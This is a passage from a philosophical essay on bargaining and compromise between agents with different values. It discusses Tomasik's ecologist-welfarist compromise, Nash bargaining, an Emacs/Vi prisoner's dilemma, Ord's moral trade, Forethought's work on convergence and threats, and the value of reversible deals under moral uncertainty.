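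Carlsmith replied that the programmers could use this argument to exclude the rest of humanity, keeping everything for themselves and promising to share it if they decided on reflection that they should. Wei Dai answered that the cases differ because other people wouldn't trust the programmers, which would lead to conflict, and because small groups have a poor record of solving moral questions on their own. These are good reasons, but the first is instrumental and the second evidential. If the only reasons against the programmers taking total control are such reasons, people who can neither resist nor contribute ideas have no protection.

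Others' values are approximate too. Harsanyi would have the donor satisfy the villagers' true preferences, which the donor has to estimate. If the donor thinks the villagers' religion is false, they may conclude that fully informed villagers would lose interest in the shrine and ask for medicine. The donor would then provide medicine, as they would have done anyway, while claiming to respect what the villagers want. One safeguard is to correct only mistakes that the villagers would recognise as mistakes, such as believing that the roof is sound when it is about to collapse.

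### Limiting the weight

The hard cases suggest some limits. The donor can follow Harsanyi in giving no weight to wishes that come from malice. They can also follow Carlsmith's suggestion of helping others when it takes few resources. That would include making a few paperclips for someone who loves them, but not if it took resources away from malaria treatment.

Cheap favours can still add up. The donor could cap the total by setting aside a fixed part of the budget, say £500 of the £10,000, for wishes they don't share. More paperclip lovers would then have to divide the same £500, and could never take money from the malaria patients. The drawback is that a million people with a reasonable request would get no more than one person would. The amount could instead grow with the square root of the number of people, so that a hundred times as many would get ten times as much. If 100 people get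 £500, 10,000 would get £5,000, but a million would get £50,000, which is more than the donor has, so this rule needs a ceiling too.

A ceiling protects the malaria patients but not the villagers, who would have to share the money with everyone else who wanted something. The commenter who questioned boundaries also pointed out that someone could create many copies of the simplest entity with a moral claim. If each copy counted in full, whoever made the most copies would get most of the £500. The donor therefore needs a rule about who counts, perhaps one that treats copies made for this purpose as a single claimant.

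These limits apply to helping people get what they want. They are much less suitable for respecting people's boundaries. A donor who has spent the £500 has done enough to help the villagers get what they want, but is still not allowed to knock down their shrine to make room for a clinic.

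## Compromise with agents who hold other values

Unlike the villagers, other agents can help or hinder the donor, which gives the donor a practical reason to compromise with them.

### Gains from a well-chosen split

Tomasik imagines two groups competing to control the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if it means removing most wild habitats. Each group values complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0. They are equally strong, so a fight is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to each.

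The ecologists may care more about the variety of species than about the number of animals, and more about large, majestic animals than about termites. The welfarists could therefore propose removing 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and keeping some of every species. Tomasik supposes that each side would value this compromise at about 60, which is more than either would expect to get by fighting.

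He also gives a formula for other possible splits,

E = 100 − W²/100,

where W is the value to the welfarists and E the value to the ecologists. Raising W from 0 to 10 costs the ecologists only 1 unit, while raising it from 90 to 100 costs them 19. Each side can make its cheap concessions first, which is why both can end up with more than half of what they want.

### When splitting doesn't pay

Some agents get increasing returns from resources. Tomasik describes one that values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size. All the available matter, M, would give it M² units of value, but half would give it only (M/2)² = M²/4. A fight with an even chance of winning everything is worth M²/2 in expectation, so this agent would rather fight than accept half. It would accept a guaranteed share only if the share were above about 71%.

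Two agents with increasing returns can't agree on a split if each needs 71% to give up an even chance of everything. But one of them could make a deal with an agent whose returns diminish fast enough. An agent who values a share s at √s is as happy with a guaranteed 25% as with an even chance of everything, so giving the first agent 71% and the second 25% leaves about 4% to divide between them. Tomasik thinks agents with increasing returns are rare.

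If value is proportional to resources, a guaranteed half is as good as an even chance of everything, and the only gain from splitting is avoiding the losses of a fight. Diminishing returns are a common source of gains from trade, but even without them, both sides may gain if they want different things. In another of Tomasik's examples, one faction needs planets, for the iron and carbon in paperclips, and the other needs stars, for the energy to run simulated minds that flourish. If neither had any use for what the other wanted, they could swap and both get everything they wanted.

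### Why terms follow power

Suppose the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning a fight and the welfarists 20%. Fighting is worth 80 to the ecologists and 20 to the welfarists, so the ecologists will refuse any deal worth less than 80 to them, however good the welfarists' arguments are. Nash's bargaining formula selects the deal that maximises (W − 20) × (E − 80), where W and E are the deal's value to the welfarists and the ecologists. That deal gives the welfarists about 33 and the ecologists about 89. If the sides were equally strong, the figures would be about 61 and 63, even though the merits of the two causes would be the same.

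Someone who weights theories by credence gives more influence to the theories they think are more likely to be true. Ord (2015) points out in *Moral Trade* that a trade also has a default option, which is what happens if the parties don't trade, and that moral uncertainty has no equivalent. Real opponents therefore don't have to stipulate a disagreement point. A person with credence 0.9 in the welfarists' view could still have to accept the ecologists' terms because the ecologists would win a fight, but it would be a mistake to become more confident in the ecologists' view for that reason.

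A group's bargaining power depends partly on how much influence it is likely to have later. Tomasik expects concern for wild animals to grow, so he wouldn't settle early for small concessions. He compares this to founders deciding whether to sell a young company. Holding out can backfire, as it did for Groupon, which turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that on the stock market by 2012.

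A side's bargaining power also depends on what it can offer. Suppose a paperclip maker has two-thirds of the power and a staple maker has one-third, but the staple maker can fit paperclips inside its staples, so each unit of resources spent on staples can also produce half a unit of paperclips. If they split the resources evenly, the paperclip maker would get 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 instead of 0.67, and the staple maker would get 0.5 instead of 0.33.

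Opponents sometimes fight even when a deal would be much better, partly because they disagree about who would win. If the ecologists and the welfarists both think they have a 70% chance of winning, each will demand at least 70, but a deal worth 70 to the welfarists is worth only 51 to the ecologists. On Tomasik's curve, two equally optimistic sides can agree only if neither puts its chances above about 62%. People may also hold some values sacred. Offering them money may make them less willing to compromise, though they may accept a concession on another sacred value.

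### The Emacs and Vi fair

Both sides can know that cooperation is better and still fail to cooperate. In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik imagines a university fair at which two clubs promote rival text editors, Emacs and Vi. Each club can spend its time organising the fair, which brings each club 10 sign-ups, or improving its own booth, which brings it 15 and the other club none. Each club considers the other's editor harmful, so it subtracts half a point for every sign-up the other gets.

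If both help organise the fair, each club gets 20 sign-ups, worth 20 − 10 = 10 points. If both work on their booths, each gets 15 sign-ups, worth 7.5 points. If only one helps, it gets 10 sign-ups and its rival gets 25, so the helper scores −2.5 and the rival 20.

| | Vi club helps | Vi club works on its booth |
|---|---|---|
| Emacs club helps | 10, 10 | −2.5, 20 |
| Emacs club works on its booth | 20, −2.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

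The Emacs club's score comes first. Whatever the Vi club does, the Emacs club scores 10 points more by working on its booth, and the same is true for the Vi club. If each club does what is best for itself, both get 7.5 when they could have had 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The clubs can gain from cooperating even though each thinks the other does harm. If each club subtracted h points for every sign-up its rival got, mutual help would be worth 20 × (1 − h) to each, and working separately would be worth 15 × (1 − h). Mutual help is therefore better as long as h is below 1, which means that each club values its own sign-ups more than it minds the other's.

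### Repetition, reputation and norms

The clubs may meet again next year. Suppose the Vi club will help until the Emacs club lets it down, and never again after that. The Emacs club scores 10 at each fair if it helps every year, or 20 at this fair and 7.5 at every later one if it lets the Vi club down now. Helping is at least as good if the chance of another fair is always 80% or more. If everyone knows which fair will be the last, neither club has this reason to help at that fair, and their cooperation at earlier fairs may also collapse.

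A club that helps its rivals gets a reputation for fairness, which makes others more willing to work with it. People also tend to feel grateful and loyal to those who have helped them, often even when they have nothing more to gain. Each act of cooperation also slightly strengthens the norm of helping people with different values, which benefits nearly everyone. Tomasik quotes research according to which scores of formerly reluctant states joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1980s and 1990s, as being non-nuclear came to seem right.

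Most of these reasons apply only when others can see what one does. Tomasik still advises against secretly harming other value systems, because a single slip could ruin one's reputation, and he thinks it best to become someone who really wants to help. He concedes that this may take "a little bit of faith". This seems the weakest part of his case, since some betrayals are very unlikely to be discovered. Someone who gives others' values intrinsic weight has a further reason to avoid even those betrayals.

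Cooperation also has drawbacks. The other side may take advantage of it, and it is harder to sustain in large groups than between two clubs. Tomasik cites Barack Obama's attempts to compromise with congressional Republicans, which he thinks repeatedly won nothing in return. He advises people to stop helping those who don't cooperate. Negotiating a small deal and checking that people keep to it can also take more effort than the deal is worth.

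How much help to give depends on how reliably people return it. If they always did, one should help whenever they would gain more than the helper would lose, because they could make up the helper's loss and both could share the rest. If they return only half of all favours, they have to give back twice the helper's loss each time for the helper to break even, so their gain has to be more than twice that loss.

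### Superrationality

Some decision theorists think cooperation can be rational even if the clubs will never meet again and nobody is watching. Douglas Hofstadter called this idea superrationality. If the two clubs reason the same way, they will probably make the same choice, so each should compare the 10 points from both helping with the 7.5 from neither helping.

We can measure how similar the clubs are by q, the probability that the Vi club makes the same choice as the Emacs club, whatever that choice is. Helping is worth 10q − 2.5(1 − q) and working on the booth is worth 7.5q + 20(1 − q), so helping is better only if q is above 0.9. Many decision theorists would reject this calculation at any value of q, because the Emacs club's choice has no effect on the Vi club's.

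Caspar Oesterheld, who wrote the section on superrationality in the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay, doubts that people are usually similar enough for the argument to work. Someone deciding whether to rescue a drowning stranger is probably not thinking about decision theory. But if the universe is large enough, it may contain many agents who reason about such choices exactly as Oesterheld does but have different values. If some of them care about what happens on Earth, and he cares about what happens where they are, he has a reason to take their values into account. This version of the argument requires several further assumptions, and nobody can check whether the distant agents are cooperating.

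### Moral trade

Ord calls an exchange a moral trade if the parties' different moral views make it possible. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he wouldn't find it hard to give up meat. Victoria cares somewhat about poverty. They agree that she will give 1% of her income to fight it for as long as he is a vegetarian, and both think the world is better as a result.

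People can trade even when their views on an issue are directly opposed. For example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. Since the two donations would largely cancel out, they agree to give the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, an anti-poverty charity they both support. The deal can work even if both are overconfident. If each believes their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, each sees the original donations as equivalent to a net $500 for their own side. They should still prefer the deal if they think a dollar given to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar given to their own side's charity.

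In 2012, a website called Repledge planned to match opposing donations to the Republicans and the Democrats and send the money to charity. It closed before making any trades, and Ord presumes that unresolved legal questions were the reason.

Moral trades also require two kinds of trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul isn't secretly eating meat. In other trades, receipts, inspections or a deposit can often solve this kind of problem. She also has to trust that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. No contract can guarantee this, and Paul himself may not know. Moral trade could even encourage bad behaviour, since someone might start eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop. Ord thinks this could reduce the benefits of moral trade but is unlikely to make it harmful overall, because people would stop making offers they thought did more harm than good.

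### Partial convergence and trade

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill consider how people might reach a mostly great future, which they argue requires getting many things right. They think the most likely way is for some people to converge on the right values and then trade with everyone else.

They doubt that nearly everyone's moral views will converge. People now agree about the value of health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement may not last once technology lets people pursue their final aims more directly. A life designed for maximum pleasure could look very different from one designed to satisfy preferences. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more, just as two walkers who set off in slightly different directions are close together after 10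 metres but can be far apart after 100 miles. Much past moral progress also happened because mistreated groups campaigned for themselves, which chickens and people who don't yet exist can't do.

Moral realism doesn't remove the difficulty, because the moral truth may seem so alien that people who learn it don't want to act on it. If there is no moral truth, there is little reason to expect people who start with different values and reflect in different ways to end up agreeing on every detail. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it would be too much of a coincidence for a mostly great future to come about without anyone aiming for it.

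Trade requires much less agreement. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia and a small minority are total utilitarians. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider minorities as small as one person in a million. Groups could also trade because they differ in how patient they are or how they feel about risk. Sometimes the same resources can serve two views, as in a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Advanced AI might make contracts impossible to break and negotiation very easy.

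The gains from compromise could be small if many groups value resources linearly, with no diminishing returns. Each would want all the galaxies for its own purposes. Great wealth may make such preferences more common, because people who have satisfied their other wants will spend what remains on the wants that can never be fully satisfied. Similar views aren't always easier to reconcile. Two people who both value worship but disagree about which god to worship may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

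Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes another possible gain, which doesn't require people to have different values. Suppose each of 1,000 people values £1 spent on themselves at 1, and £1 spent on reducing poverty at 0.01. Acting alone, each will keep the money. But if all of them give £1, each loses 1 and gains 1,000 × 0.01 = 10.

### How threats could destroy the gains

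An ordinary trade leaves both parties better off than if they had never met, while a threat works by making the other party worse off if they refuse. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources.

The deep ecologists could do something similar. When they had an 80% chance of winning, the welfarists got about 33 from the bargain, compared with 20 from a fight. Suppose the ecologists could commit themselves, without losing anything, to making animals suffer if the talks failed, so that failure was worth −50 to the welfarists. Under Nash's formula, the welfarists would then get only about 14, less than the 20 they would get from fighting an opponent who made no threats.

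If Alice carries out her threat, the loss may be far greater. Many moral views give bad things more weight than good ones, and some bad things may take fewer resources to produce. Suppose a unit of resources spent on carrying out threats does 20 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. If 5% of all resources go to threats and the rest is spent well, the total value is 0.95 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05, a net harm. Even if nobody ever carries out a threat, people with good values may lose most of their resources to extortion, because they may be less willing to make threats themselves.

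Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that they haven't studied threats in depth and are unsure whether everyone would accept a legal system that prevented threats. Trade could also fail because a few people hold all the power, or because a majority bans things that only a minority values. MacAskill's best guess is that, if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve 5–10% of its potential value, setting aside the risk of suffering on a vast scale. He had previously put the figure below 1%.

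### Objections to relying on trade

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a forum review, objects that moral trade is important only if some people, but not most, have correct moral views and those people have significant power. The reviewer calls this combination "very specific" and suspects it is unlikely. The objection seems too strong for views that are easy to satisfy alongside others, since even a tiny minority might get what it wants through trade. It is more convincing if the correct view is linear in resources, because its supporters would then achieve little beyond what their own share of resources allowed.

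The review also objects that Moorhouse and MacAskill assume without argument that people would discover moral truths by reflecting. If people discover them in some other way, more reflection might not produce even a minority with the right values.

A commenter on *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) questioned the argument that concentrated power makes a good outcome less likely. A small ruling group chosen at random is more likely than a large one to contain nobody with the right values, but also more likely to consist largely of people who have them. The commenter concluded that concentration is still bad if people with the right values can achieve a lot with a little power, and MacAskill replied that this was the argument he had intended. For example, if the value of the future is the square root of the share of power these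 people hold, a guaranteed 10% share is worth about 0.32, while a 10% chance of complete control is worth 0.1 in expectation.

The same commenter suggested that people who seek moral truth might gradually persuade everyone else, without having to trade with them. Moorhouse answered that bad ideas may spread more easily than good ones.

In a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of their earlier essay, Carl Shulman argued that improving one factor achieves little if the future's value is the product of a great many. He therefore thinks that preventing a disaster, such as a permanent dictatorship, gains much more in worlds where bargaining and better reasoning reliably produce good results. MacAskill agreed that such worlds deserve more attention. Shulman's argument strengthens the case for protecting the conditions for trade, but it doesn't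 show that trade is more likely to succeed.

### Bargains struck on rough values

All these calculations assume that the parties know what they want. None of these writers works out in detail how to bargain with approximate values, so most of what follows is an inference from their arguments.

Tomasik describes compromise as "resilient to changes in our moral outlook", and his example supports this up to a point. When the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, a fight is worth 80 by ecologist values and 20 by welfarist values, while the bargain is worth 89 and 33. The bargain is better by both sets of values, so an ecologist who later becomes a welfarist won't regret it.

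But this protection covers only the views that the parties took into account when they bargained. The ecologists gained by giving up the animals they cared about least, such as insects. If they later concluded that insects matter as much as elephants, they would have given up something valuable for very little in return. Bargains are especially prone to this kind of error because each side first offers whatever its own value function rates lowest.

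Ord thinks moral trade is unlikely to make the world worse according to the correct moral view, because people's moral views probably cluster around the truth, and making the world better by their standards should usually make it better by the correct standard. This is a reason to expect the average trade to improve the world, but it is a weaker reason when both parties overlook the same good, or when something changes hands because its owner has overlooked its value.

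Suppose the donor owns a building that a village uses as a school, and the donor's value function gives schooling no weight. A company offers to take the building permanently and fund a clinic that will add 5 years of healthy life every year for ten years. Alternatively, the company will rent the building one year at a time and fund a smaller clinic that adds 4 years of healthy life per year. The donor has credence 0.3 that schooling matters, in which case the school is worth 12 years of healthy life per year, and expects to know after a year whether it does.

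| | If schooling doesn't matter | If schooling matters | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent deal | 50 | −70 | 14 |
| Yearly rental | 40 | −8 | 25.6 |

If schooling turns out to matter, the donor who chose the rental ends it after the first year, having gained 4 and lost 12. The rental is the better deal as long as its clinic adds more than about 2.4 healthy years a year. But if the donor will never learn whether schooling matters, they can't use the right to end the rental. The rental is then worth only 40 − 0.3 × 120 = 4, and they should prefer the permanent deal.

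Reversible terms can make parties less willing to commit. The company may not build even a small clinic if it could lose the building after a year, and an ecologist is less likely to disarm if the welfarists can cancel the agreement once it suits them. Unbreakable contracts solve this trust problem but make mistakes permanent. The parties could agree on a fixed term followed by a review, or let either side leave if it compensates the other.

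The forum review of MacAskill's essays raises a similar concern about treaties on the use of space, since an early treaty might prevent people from writing a better one later with the help of advanced AI. Waiting is also risky, because one side may become so powerful that it no longer needs to bargain.

Some deals are easy to reverse because each side does its part a little at a time. Victoria and Paul can end theirs whenever they like. If Paul decides after three years that animals do matter, he will have lost nothing by avoiding meat, and if Victoria changes her mind about poverty, she can stop giving. The agreement about wild animals is harder to reverse, because nobody may be able to bring back a species once it is gone. The welfarists' offer to keep some of every kind is therefore especially valuable to ecologists who are unsure how much insects matter, since they could breed more insects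 later.
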